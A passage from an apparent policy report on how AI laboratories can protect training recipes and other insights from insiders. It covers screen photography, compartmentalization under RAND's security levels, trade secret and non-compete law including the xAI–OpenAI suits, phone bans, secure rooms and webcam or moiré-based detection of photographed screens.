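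Access records are weaker evidence because they show who opened a page but not who photographed it. In Ding's case, Google had records of the copying itself, so its investigators could reconstruct a year of theft. If an employee were suspected of photographing a screen, investigators would find only a list of pages that the employee had been entitled to read. The list is more informative if the employee opened far more pages than their work required or opened them at odd hours, but opening 24 pages in an evening might look like finishing a task.

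Google's two cases also suggest that a company could improve its response by searching its own records as soon as it catches someone. Each time Google's systems caught someone, the company asked for a signed statement about what the person had taken and deleted. Such a statement can help later in court, but it relies on the honesty of an employee the company already suspects. Ding's statement was useless as a description of what he had taken. Google found his earlier uploads once it searched its own records, and it could have done so three weeks sooner, when he was still an employee and had not yet booked his flight to Beijing.

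### Why known cases cannot give a rate

The number of prosecutions doesn't show how often employees photograph secrets, or whether they photograph them more often than they upload them, because it leaves out undetected thefts.

The distortion can reverse which method appears more common. Suppose employees commit 20 thefts by upload and 100 by camera, and companies detect half of the uploads but only 2 percent of the photography. The known cases would then be ten uploads and two camera thefts. An observer would conclude that uploads were five times as common as photography, when the reverse was true. These detection rates are invented, but a large gap is likely because DLP monitors uploads and not phones.

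A theft leads to criminal charges only if the employer notices it and reports it instead of quietly dismissing the employee, and prosecutors decide the case is worth bringing. If employers noticed a fifth of thefts and reported half of those, and prosecutors brought charges in half of the reported cases, one theft in 20 would reach court and the public would not hear of the other 19.

For the same reason, an AI laboratory with no known camera thefts can't conclude that it has had none. If each theft had a 1 percent chance of becoming public, 50 thefts would leave no public case about 60 percent of the time:

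0.99^50 ≈ 0.6

Thefts can also take years to become public. The first uploads in the Ghandali indictment date from August 2021, and the charges became public four and a half years later. Ding was indicted 22 months after his first upload. TSMC filed its complaint up to two years after Chen began asking for information. Even if companies eventually caught every thief, many thefts from 2025 and 2026 would still be unknown in October 2026.

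The known thieves are also unlikely to be typical. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show behaviour like Ding's, "but not quite as blatantly". Ding had advertised Google's technology to investors while he still worked there. Someone who photographs one page, tells nobody and uses the idea in her next job does little to attract attention. AI developers have most reason to worry about this kind of thief, since one page may be all a competitor needs.

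Prosecutors' priorities also shape the record. The Wire China describes the first Trump administration's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 but promised to pursue such espionage in other ways, and Ding's was the kind of case the Justice Department wanted. A theft with a foreign connection is therefore more likely to become public than one that benefits a domestic rival. The cases can't be used to determine which nationality or destination accounts for most leaks, or to test Dean's assumption that 0.5 percent of the people with access to a leading laboratory's insights are passing them on.

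The Taiwanese convictions show that insiders leaked commercially important process secrets from a company that guards them closely, and prosecutors there attribute at least part of the copying to photography. The San Jose indictment, if a court accepts it, shows that someone can photograph hundreds of screens over several months without the employer's controls raising an alarm.

To estimate how often companies miss photography, researchers would need to know how many attempts were made. In the 2016 shoulder-surfing experiments, the organizers knew how many times their testers had tried. An AI developer could similarly ask a few trusted employees to photograph harmless documents during normal work, then count how many attempts its security team noticed. This would measure the chance of detection at that company, but not how many of its staff are stealing.

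## Memorized knowledge, and what compartments and trade secret law can do about it

A researcher who leaves with a memorized method has no file or photograph to find. Her employer can organize the work so that she learns less of what matters, and it can sue if she or her next employer uses what she remembers.

### Why experts need to remember so little

A specialist who reads a page of research notes remembers only what is new to her, which may be a single changed step.

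In experiments published in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University studied this effect in a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared and all three placed only a few correctly.

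Chase and Simon timed the pauses between placements and found that players put pieces down in quick bursts. Each burst seemed to be a familiar group, such as a castled king behind its pawns. The master's advantage was knowing larger groups, rather than simply having a better memory, so a few items in short-term memory covered more of the board.

Three players are a tiny sample, and Simon later revised one of the conclusions. In 1996 he and Fernand Gobet pooled later studies and found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. The large advantage on real positions has held up, though, and a similar one appears outside chess. In 1981 McKeithen and colleagues gave programmers short programs to study. Experts recalled far more than novices when the lines were in working order, but not when they were shuffled.

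A simple calculation shows how much this helps someone who wants to remember a training recipe, the combination of techniques and settings that a company uses to train a model. Suppose the recipe has 60 settings with 16 plausible values each. A newcomer has to remember 60 × 4 = 240 bits, slightly more than the order of a shuffled deck of cards. A specialist notices that 57 of the settings are the ones every laboratory uses. There are 34,220 ways to choose three settings out of 60, so she needs about 15 bits to remember which three are unusual and 12 bits for their values:

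log₂(34,220) + 3 × 4 ≈ 27 bits

An eight-digit telephone number holds the same amount of information. A design with many unconventional features would take longer to learn, but a specialist who understands why it works can reconstruct some details instead of remembering them.

### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

An employee who wants to memorize another team's recipe has to open it, and the access log will record that. But a researcher who helped develop the recipe already knows it from her ordinary work, and she can't hand that knowledge back when she resigns.

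Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees might not realize that what they know is proprietary. After three years at one company, a person can mistake its private tricks for common practice in the field. In its working notes, the research team treated insights as ideas that a person could explain in a 30-minute call, and stressed the importance of knowing what does not work. A researcher who remembers that her old team wasted four months on an approach will probably not try it at her new company, which saves that time even if she never mentions the failure.

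The RAND team suggests confidentiality agreements, screening of departing staff and clear warnings about the consequences of disclosure. These measures can remind honest people what they may not disclose, but they do little to stop dishonest ones. They also can't stop an honest person from using judgement she formed partly from her old employer's failures.

### How compartments limit what one person knows

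Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person sees only the part their work requires. RAND treats it as the central principle of insight security. It's also one of the few measures that address memorized knowledge, because it limits what each person learns.

A company begins by classifying its insights. RAND's benchmarks suggest labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", based on how much harm disclosure would do. The company then decides where to draw the boundaries, and might separate the design of new models from the processing of training data, or existing capabilities from future research. RAND leaves this choice to the company because the right boundaries depend on how its teams work.

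Next, the company lists who may enter each compartment and makes its computer systems enforce the list. Some compartments get a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents, and the key to the codewords is also secret. Staff sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Finally, the company records what moves across compartment boundaries. If someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place, an alert prompts a review.

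RAND illustrates the levels with a fictional company that has found a cheaper recipe for training models. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the communications are secure, but any employee can still open the recipe.

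| Level | What separates the compartments | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers' judgement and custom | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, access lists that software enforces, monitoring of transfers | A researcher with access writes a summary that omits the recipe, and the transfer triggers an alert because it is the first between the two compartments |
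| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, and tracking of derived files by the operating system | Two authorized people approve the request, and her copy carries a unique marker |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | An administrative office relays the request, a security officer reviews the summary, and two people carry it over on removable media |

At every level in the table, Dr. Chen learns roughly the same thing about how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, and she would take that knowledge with her if she later moved to a competitor. The biggest reduction in what she can memorize comes at ISL2, where she stops seeing the full recipe, and this is also the cheapest step. The later levels mostly protect against intruders and colleagues who ignore the rules. They matter because a busy team leader at ISL2 could still send her everything.

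To limit how much one person learns over time, ISL5 adds a rule that staff in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to two at once and may need a cooling-off period before moving between them. At lower levels, a researcher who changes teams every year could eventually know most of the company's secrets without breaking a rule.

The unique marker at ISL4 traces a copied document, but not an idea that someone retells in their own words. RAND's benchmarks also include giving different groups slightly altered versions of a recipe and watching for one of them to appear outside. This could work even when someone retells the recipe from memory, because an altered number is as easy to remember as a correct one. However, the company's own researchers would sometimes work from wrong settings, and a competitor that used the stolen version privately might never reveal it.

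AI assistants can undo the separation between compartments. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an employee can ask a company's assistant about one component at a time, over several sessions, and assemble the answers later. Each question looks harmless, and there is no bulk download to set off an alarm. Some assistants also let users export their accumulated history to another account, so a departing employee could take a summary of years of work. A company that builds compartments therefore has to apply the same limits to its assistant as to the person asking.

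### A training recipe before and after the split

Suppose 120 people at a company know a training recipe that halves the computation needed to train a model. The recipe has four parts that contribute equally. The company divides the staff into four teams of 29, each of which knows one part, and only four leaders know all the parts. The number of people who know the whole recipe falls from 120 to four, while 33 people know each part.

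Dean's assumption in *Security Forecast*, that 0.5 percent of insiders are passing information to an adversary, can turn those headcounts into rough probabilities. If people leak independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance that someone leaks the whole recipe is 45 percent if 120 people know it and 2 percent if four people do. An adversary could also assemble the recipe from four separate leaks, one from each team, but the chance of that is about one in 3,000.

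The chance that something leaks is still 45 percent, because all 120 people still know at least one part, but a leak is now worth less. At the pace of progress described earlier, the full recipe is worth eight months to a rival and each part two months. Before the split, the rival's expected gain is 0.45 × 8, or about 3.6 months. Afterwards, each part has a 15 percent chance of leaking, so the expected gain is 4 × 0.15 × 2, or about 1.2 months, a reduction of two-thirds.

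A capable adversary would try to identify the four leaders and focus its recruiting on them rather than choose people at random, so the 2 percent is probably too low. But a company can vet and support four people far more carefully than 120.

The example also assumes that the recipe can be divided, but many valuable insights can't be. DeepMind's Chinchilla finding fits in one sentence, and half of that sentence would be useless to the people planning a training run. A company can still restrict such an insight to fewer people. Even when a recipe can be divided, the parts give clues about one another. A summary of how efficiency varies with the data might let an expert guess what the hidden method does, for the same reason that she needs to remember so little of the method.

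### What compartments cost in research

Compartments delay the exchanges that produce new ideas. Dr. Chen could ask her question in one message at an open company, but at ISL5 it involves at least an administrator, two researchers, a security officer and a physical handover. She also can't ask a follow-up question in the corridor, because she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ban on belonging to two compartments as particularly hard for AI research, since researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

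Nobody seems to have measured how much compartments slow research at an AI company, but the worked example shows how large the slowdown would have to be to cancel the benefit. The split reduced a rival's expected gain by 2.4 months. If compartments slow the company's own research by 10 percent, it loses 2.4 months of progress in two years, which equals the benefit of protecting one recipe of this value in that time. Compartments would clearly be worthwhile with a dozen such recipes, but might not be with a slowdown of 50 percent. This comparison assumes that a month lost by the company matters as much as a month gained by its rival, which won't be true for every company.

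In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman told a story that suggests how large the slowdown might be. A group of young recruits ran calculations for the atomic bomb without knowing what the numbers were for, and solved three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months. Feynman may have embellished the story, and the group had also changed its methods, so the ninefold improvement doesn't show how much secrecy slows work in general. Los Alamos also illustrates the other risk, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who knew the design of the plutonium bomb, passed it to the Soviet Union.

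Little is publicly known about current practice at AI laboratories, and an outsider can't tell how many people at any leading laboratory know a complete training recipe. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced a policy of "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was also inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. This resembles ISL2 or part of ISL3. RAND's team suggests that most leading developers might already have the measures in its lower levels, and its illustration labels ISL1, which has no compartments, as current best practice. The team also describes need-to-know sharing as a meaningful departure from the open culture at many organizations.

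### When using a remembered secret is illegal

US trade secret law covers memorized secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets companies sue over trade secrets in federal court, defines them to include technical information "whether tangible or intangible". The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't generally know it. An algorithmic insight can easily qualify. An employee who learned it at work may lawfully know it, but she breaks the law if she has a duty to keep it secret and discloses or uses it without permission.

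The best-known decision on memorized information is *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), in which agents had left an insurance agency for a competitor and solicited their former clients. The trial judge awarded damages over written client information but not over clients whom one agent had solicited from memory. The Washington Supreme Court rejected the distinction, holding that if the client information was a trade secret, it made no difference whether the agent had written it down or remembered it.

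The decision binds only courts in Washington State, but it interprets the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form. A rule that protected only documents would have favored employees with good memories, and it would have made little sense for algorithmic insights, which a specialist can reproduce without notes.

The Washington court also recognized that employees may use their general knowledge, skill and experience in a new job. It is hard to decide where an AI researcher's general skill ends. Knowing how to adjust the speed at which a model learns is a professional skill, but the exact schedule of speeds that her former employer found for an unreleased model is probably a trade secret. Knowing that a certain family of schedules tends to fail could be either, depending on whether other laboratories know it too.

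Compartments help a company prove its side of this argument. Under the DTSA, it has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and a signed agreement that covers a specific compartment is better evidence than a general promise to protect all confidential information. The company also has to say what the secret is. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, notes that a growing number of courts require a plaintiff to identify it with "sufficient particularity". A list of classified insights made before anyone resigned gives the company a precise record to cite.

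Damages offer some deterrence. According to Quinn Emanuel, courts can add up to twice the actual damages if the misappropriation was willful and malicious, though an employer loses its right to these extra damages if it omits a required whistleblower notice from its contracts. But damages can't make a competitor forget the method, so employers would rather prevent the disclosure.

### Inevitable disclosure and non-compete agreements

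Some courts have barred an employee from a new job on the theory that she could not do it without using her former employer's secrets. Lawyers call this theory inevitable disclosure. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995. William Redmond had run PepsiCo's business in California and knew its plans for pricing and marketing sports drinks. He accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, which owned the rival brand Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with PepsiCo but not a noncompete agreement.

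PepsiCo didn't claim that he had taken documents. The court held that he would inevitably rely on its plans at Quaker unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", and upheld an order that kept him out of the job until May 1995. The court also held his lack of candour about the move against him.

The reasoning fits AI research well. A researcher who knows which methods failed at her old company can't plan new experiments as if she didn't know. But the same reasoning would let an employer block almost any expert from taking almost any similar job, and the employer would have a stronger case against more skilled experts.

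California's courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a sales executive had moved from one lock manufacturer to another. The state's Court of Appeal refused to treat disclosure as inevitable because, in Beck Reed Riden's summary, doing so would turn an ordinary employment contract into an agreement not to compete. Even when a former employee knows a secret and has taken a similar job, an employer in California has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret, or offer real evidence of a threat to do so.

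California also voids most non-compete agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since January 2024, the rule has explicitly covered agreements that employees signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a researcher can usually leave one and start work at another immediately.

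The DTSA falls between Chicago's position and California's. A federal court can issue an order against threatened misappropriation, but the order can't stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also can't conflict with a state law against restraints on work, so an employer can't use the federal statute to avoid California's rule.

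Other places give employers more power. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them while they waited. After a year, some of what a researcher remembers would be out of date, but some methods could still be useful.

California's rule is arguably good for the industry. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that free movement of engineers spread knowledge among Silicon Valley's companies and helped the region overtake its rival near Boston, where employers could enforce non-compete agreements. A laboratory that loses a secret when one employee leaves may gain another with its next hire. This argument is weaker if the concern is a foreign state or a dangerous capability, because the exchange then isn't mutual.

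### xAI's suit over engineers who left for OpenAI

The most informative recent dispute between AI laboratories began in the summer of 2025, when eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's xAI for OpenAI or accepted jobs there. xAI sued OpenAI that September, alleging that two engineers had copied confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. xAI claimed that Xuechen Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that Jimmy Fraiture had copied source code and internal documents to a personal device.

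On 24 February 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed the suit but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). She did not think that several departures at about the same time showed OpenAI had asked for the files. She was also not persuaded by xAI's point that the engineers had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app.

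xAI's second attempt moved closer to the question of remembered knowledge. It claimed that OpenAI had fallen behind in reinforcement learning and other techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and that OpenAI wanted to learn what Li understood about them, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The new allegations relied on what happened in the hiring process, where OpenAI had asked Li about his past work. An interview of this kind is an obvious opportunity for a secret to leak, since the candidate wants to impress and needs nothing but memory.

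Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported that she considered questions about a candidate's past projects routine in hiring, and that asking them did not amount to encouraging theft. A different ruling would have exposed employers to liability whenever they asked what an applicant had worked on. It is unclear whether xAI has appealed.

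The decision suggests that a company will struggle to hold a competitor responsible for remembered knowledge unless it can show that the competitor asked for a specific secret, knowingly received one or used one. It doesn't give engineers permission to reveal secrets in interviews, because Lin ruled only on whether xAI had made a sufficient case against OpenAI. xAI's separate suit against Li concerns his own conduct.

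Copied files gave xAI far more leverage. Early in the case against Li, it obtained a temporary order that barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information in his possession was deleted. OpenAI withdrew its offer. Someone could find, count and erase that material, but there is no equivalent procedure for what Li remembered. But Beck Reed Riden points out that because Li never started work at OpenAI, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used anything he knew or had taken.

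Other disputes in the industry are also mostly about files. Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee in September 2025 over more than 100 documents that the employee allegedly took. As with the criminal cases, this is partly because taking files leaves evidence, and a download log is much easier to put before a judge than a suspicion about what a former colleague remembers.

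Even if a case reaches trial, someone who works from memory leaves less evidence of use than someone who copies files. Courts have sometimes inferred copying from a competitor's product. In a case about the design program AutoCAD, the competitor's software allegedly contained the same bugs as the original. Someone who rebuilds a method from memory writes new code, which is unlikely to share the original's bugs. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a dispute between makers of self-driving cars, the court relied partly on how quickly the new company had progressed. It had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert testified that independent development in that time was impossible. Speed would be weaker evidence against a large AI laboratory, which employs hundreds of researchers, releases better models every few months and could often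 have found the same method independently.

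## Keeping cameras away from screens and detecting them

An employer can keep cameras out of the room, disable them, narrow the angle from which a screen is readable, or use software to spot someone taking a picture. All of these are easier in an office than in an employee's home, where several have no effect.

### Phone bans and camera glasses

The simplest control is to have staff store their devices in lockers before they enter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce this at ISL4, the level for defence against leading state agencies, where staff must leave phones, laptops, wearables and USB drives outside secure research areas. They also recommend screening people at the exit for drives, printouts and photographs, which can mean searching bags and clothing.

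The ISL4 rule depends on who owns a device, so staff may still bring in company-managed phones, which can photograph a screen as easily as personal ones. The benchmark calls for a hardened mode, such as Apple's Lockdown Mode, on phones that staff use for sensitive work, but Lockdown Mode leaves the camera working. To stop photography, a company would also have to disable or remove the cameras in its own devices.

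A phone ban relies on honesty or on searches, since someone can put one phone in the locker and keep another. If 500 people cross the boundary four times a day and each search takes 30 seconds, searching everyone takes almost 17 hours of guard time a day. Random searches take less time. If guards search one exit in 20, they have a 64 percent chance of catching an employee who carries a phone out once a day for 20 days, but only a 5 percent chance of catching someone who does it once, and once may be enough to take a short insight.

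Chipmakers already have strict phone bans. 小丰子3C俱樂部, a Taiwanese phone blog, says that everyone who enters a TSMC factory hands in their phone at the entrance and uses a custom-ordered one inside, though some staff can now use smartphones. The blog relies on readers' comments, so the details are uncertain. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Liberty Times, reported that photographing process files also broke TSMC's information-protection policy, even without evidence of an outside leak. Such a rule lets an employer discipline someone for taking a picture without proving where it went.

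Camera glasses make a ban harder to enforce. The camera points wherever the wearer looks, so an employee can photograph a screen without holding up a device. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's camera glasses, said in February 2026 that it had sold more than 7 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. A small light on Meta's glasses shows other people when the camera is recording, but guards and colleagues can't rely on it. 404 Media reported in October 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling the light for customers for about $60.

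"Wearables" in the ISL4 benchmark is broad enough to include these glasses. But many people need prescription lenses to read a screen, so a company can't simply tell them to leave their glasses in a locker. It would have to require them to wear an ordinary pair in secure areas, and its guards would have to tell the two kinds apart.

### Software that switches a camera off

Some companies let staff keep their phones but disable the cameras on site. Samsung disables the camera and audio recording to prevent leaks, according to SamMobile (2021), citing a Nikkei report.

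*State of the Art of Anti-Screen Capture Protection Techniques*, by Lee et al., describes how employers can disable capture functions on employees' phones within a defined area, and why staff dislike it. The employee installs mobile device management, software that lets an employer set rules for a phone. The software has to keep running until the phone leaves the area, which slows the phone and drains its battery. The administrator can also review all the data on the phone, and large companies have run into conflict with unions over privacy. A lighter version restricts capture only while a particular app is open, which protects documents inside the app but not a document on a laptop next to the phone.

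The software can also fail if someone takes control of the phone's operating system. Samsung Knox (2026), the phone maker's security business, warns that an attacker could override a camera block while the phone still shows its user or administrator that the block is working. Samsung has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells protection against such attacks, but the Pegasus spyware it cites has secretly captured images on phones it took over.

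A simpler problem is that some phones never had the software. The phone in the San Jose indictment belonged to Khosravi's wife, who didn't work for Company 2, so the company had no authority over it.

### Secure rooms and privacy filters

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building where the US government allows people to handle certain highly classified intelligence. People may not bring personal phones, smartwatches or cameras into a SCIF. The US Intelligence Community's directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705, 2010) requires every SCIF to meet the same physical and technical standards. Detailed building rules accompany the directive, and NCSC's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) revised their chapter on spaces for staff from allied countries.

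Security Industry Association (2026) counts more than ten thousand such secure areas in the private sector, at small businesses as well as large ones. Apart from the locks, the heavy doors and the absence of personal devices, most look like ordinary offices. A private company usually needs a government sponsor to get a room accredited, but can build one to the same standard without a sponsor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that standard at ISL5 for the most valuable insights.

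Most of a SCIF's construction protects against outsiders. Emersion Design (2026), an architecture firm, describes motion detectors, infrared sensors and magnetic switches that raise an alarm if someone breaks in. None of these can detect a phone in an authorized person's pocket. To keep phones out, a SCIF depends on the lockers in its entrance vestibule and on the people who enforce their use. Radio shielding, which appears at ISL4, can stop a hidden phone from sending a photograph, but the phone's owner can still carry the photograph out.

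Even a well-enforced phone ban doesn't stop people from taking printouts out and photographing them elsewhere. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the US Air National Guard who posted classified documents online, worked in a SCIF. According to the FBI, he first transcribed documents at work, but worried that someone would notice, so he took papers home and photographed them there. ISL4's exit screening includes printouts for this reason.

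A court can be stricter because it has few readers to supervise. In a trade secret case over an older TSMC process, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court let the defendant and his lawyer read sensitive files only on its own premises and equipment (*刑事裁定 115年度刑營聲字第5號*, 2026). It also forbade them to photograph the files or copy them by hand. An AI company could use a reading room like this for a few documents, but researchers can't do their daily work without taking notes.

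A privacy filter is a sheet over the screen that blocks light travelling sideways. A typical filter darkens the picture for anyone more than about 30 degrees off centre. At a distance of 60 centimetres, the picture is clear for only about 35 centimetres to either side, so a colleague at the next desk sees a dark screen. The filter doesn't stop the person at the keyboard from photographing the screen. ISL4 calls for filters near walkways and in rooms that visitors use, where they help prevent shoulder surfing.

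### Why remote work removes most of these controls

An employee who reads confidential documents at home can keep her phone beside the laptop, since nobody searches her at the door. Software that disables the phone's camera on site turns it back on when she leaves. No colleagues are there to notice if she raises the phone, and the people she lives with haven't agreed to the company's rules.

Samsung's remote-access system blocked screenshots, so an employee displayed files on a monitor and photographed them, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Samsung Electronics Caught Attempting to 'Leak' Core Semiconductor Technology*. Samsung had extended the system to all remote workers after the pandemic began. It became suspicious when it found in its records that the employee had viewed hundreds of semiconductor files in one day, though photographing a single page would not have stood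 out. TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak* (2025) reports that staff at another chipmaker, TSMC, also exploited remote work to photograph documents, and attributes more than 700 pictures to one former engineer.

RAND's benchmarks restrict remote work more tightly as the levels rise:

| | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal devices | Barred from networks that carry insights | Left outside secure research areas | Left outside secure research areas |
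| Remote work | Company-managed devices only | Only from a few approved, fixed office locations | None |
| Rooms | Screens and whiteboards out of view from outside | Soundproof rooms, radio shielding, exit screening | Government standards for secure rooms |

An ISL3 company can therefore let a researcher read a valuable insight at home, provided she uses a company laptop. Moving to ISL4 would end that, and a company that promised remote work when hiring might lose some employees. A compromise is to make only the most sensitive pages unavailable from home.

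### Webcam software that looks for a raised phone

A webcam is one of the few ways to detect someone photographing a screen at home. SearchInform (2023), which sells DLP software, describes a system that takes webcam stills when an employee opens certain programs, websites or types of file, or at set times. The software checks each still for a phone in the employee's hands and notifies a security officer if it finds one. AnySecura advertises software that monitors the webcam feed continuously, locks the screen within half a second of detecting a phone, and also reacts if someone covers the webcam.

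Stills can miss a quick photograph. If the software takes one still a minute and the employee holds her phone up for five seconds, it has a one-in-12 chance of catching her. Continuous video removes the gaps between stills, but half a second may be long enough to take a picture before the screen locks.

The suppliers publish little about accuracy. Zecurion says its detector recognizes phones of any model in any colour of case, and AnySecura promotes the speed of its own. Nobody seems to have published independent measurements of how often these products catch an employee photographing a screen or raise a false alarm.

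The closest research is on cheating in online exams. *Cheating Detection Pipeline for Online Interviews and Exams* (2021) used recordings of 10 to 25 minutes in which participants deliberately broke the rules. Some phones were barely visible because participants held them to their ears. The researchers counted a phone as cheating only if some part of it was in view, so an accuracy score on these recordings would leave out phones that the webcam couldn't see. Such phones matter even more in an office, where a laptop's webcam may not show a phone pointed at a second monitor.

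A detector's designers must also set the confidence score at which it raises an alarm. *Talent-Interview* (2023), another exam system, uses two thresholds. It ignores detections that score below the lower one, labels those between the two as suspicious, and reports a phone for those above the higher one. Lowering the thresholds would catch more phones but produce more false alarms.

False alarms matter because real photography is probably rare. Suppose 1,000 employees each spend eight hours a day at a screen, and the software raises one false alarm per 100 hours:

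1,000 × 8 ÷ 100 = 80 false alarms a day

At 80 false alarms a day, the software would raise 20,000 over a year of 250 working days. If employees photograph screens five times a year and the software catches four, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. Reviewing 80 alarms at two minutes each would take less than three hours a day, which a large company could staff. But a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms set off by coffee mugs and calculators is likely to dismiss a real phone too.

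One false alarm per 100 hours is a demanding target. Software that checks one frame a second examines 360,000 frames in that time, so if it wrongly detected a phone in one frame in 1,000, it would make 360 errors. Requiring detections in several consecutive frames would remove brief errors, but not those caused by a mug on the desk that the software keeps mistaking for a phone. Many alarms would also involve real phones, because people pick them up to read messages or get a login code.

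A company can reduce false alarms by monitoring only while sensitive documents are open. If they are open for 5 percent of screen time, the same software produces four false alarms a day instead of 80. The software could also lock the screen automatically, so that no one would need to review a picture of the employee. With 80 false alarms a day, each employee would have to unlock her screen about once every 12 working days.

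South Korean companies are looking for other signals too. Asia Business Daily's *Warning Triggered by Camera Shutter Detection* reported in January 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix were discussing new measures after a series of leaks. Phones sold in South Korea make a shutter sound under an industry standard, so software could detect it. This method would be much less useful in the United States, where people can silence their phone cameras.

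### The privacy objection to webcam monitoring

A webcam used to detect phones also records the employee's face and home, and anyone who walks behind her. She may reasonably doubt that her employer will use the footage only to look for phones, since it could also show how often she leaves her desk. Requiring a live webcam in front of every researcher also gives intruders more cameras to take over, some of which may face whiteboards.

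An employer can reply that the software can analyse each frame on the laptop, delete it immediately and keep a picture only when it detects a phone. The employer can also turn the webcam on only for sensitive documents, and let employees read those in the office instead. These limits answer much of the objection, but employees still have to trust that the company has set up the software as promised and won't change it without telling them.

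The law may require such limits. In 2022 a Dutch court ruled against Chetu, an American software company that had dismissed a remote worker in the Netherlands for refusing to keep his webcam on all day. The court found that this monitoring violated his right to private life and ordered Chetu to compensate him. European data protection law also requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse consent to an employer. A company would struggle to justify constant webcam monitoring in an office where employees could leave their phones in lockers instead. It has more need for monitoring when employees work from home, but the monitoring also intrudes more on their privacy there.

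California's courts have been more permissive toward employers. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the manager of a children's home had hidden a camera in an office that two employees shared, to find out who was viewing pornography on a computer at night. The state's Supreme Court found that the camera intruded on the employees' reasonable expectation of privacy, but it ruled for the employer because the surveillance was narrow and had a serious purpose. The manager had switched the camera on only after the two employees had gone home. Daily monitoring of 1,000 people would be harder to describe as narrow, though an employer that announced it would be in a stronger legal position than one that hid a camera.

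### Detecting a photographed screen on the phone

Software can also check a photograph for signs that it shows a screen. When a camera photographs a screen, the camera's sensor grid interferes with the screen's pixel grid and creates wavy lines called moiré patterns. The photograph may also have softer edges and uneven brightness.

*Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, April 2026) proposed using these signs to stop people from forwarding such pictures. When someone tries to share an image from a protected app, a neural network estimates whether it is an original photograph or a photograph of a screen. The app blocks the image if it seems to be a photograph of a screen, or if the detector isn't available.

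The researchers collected 1,500 original photographs and 1,500 photographs of those pictures on screens. They tested the detector on 450 images not used in training, 225 of each kind. It wrongly blocked about four originals (1.78 percent) and missed about two photographed screens (0.89 percent). The researchers report an overall accuracy of 98.89 percent, which implies 445 correct results, but six errors would leave 444. A standard image-recognition network scored 94.22 percent. Blurring the photographed screens and changing their contrast reduced detection by 2 to 3 percent.

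Those results are good for the dating app the researchers had in mind, but they may not carry over to a page of code. The test images were ordinary photographs, not documents. The detector also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so each pixel it examines stands for about 240 pixels of a 12-megapixel photograph, which could remove fine detail that distinguishes a photographed page. The title describes the system as "on-device", but the demonstration sent images to a server for checking, and Sood and colleagues only outline how to run the detector on a phone.

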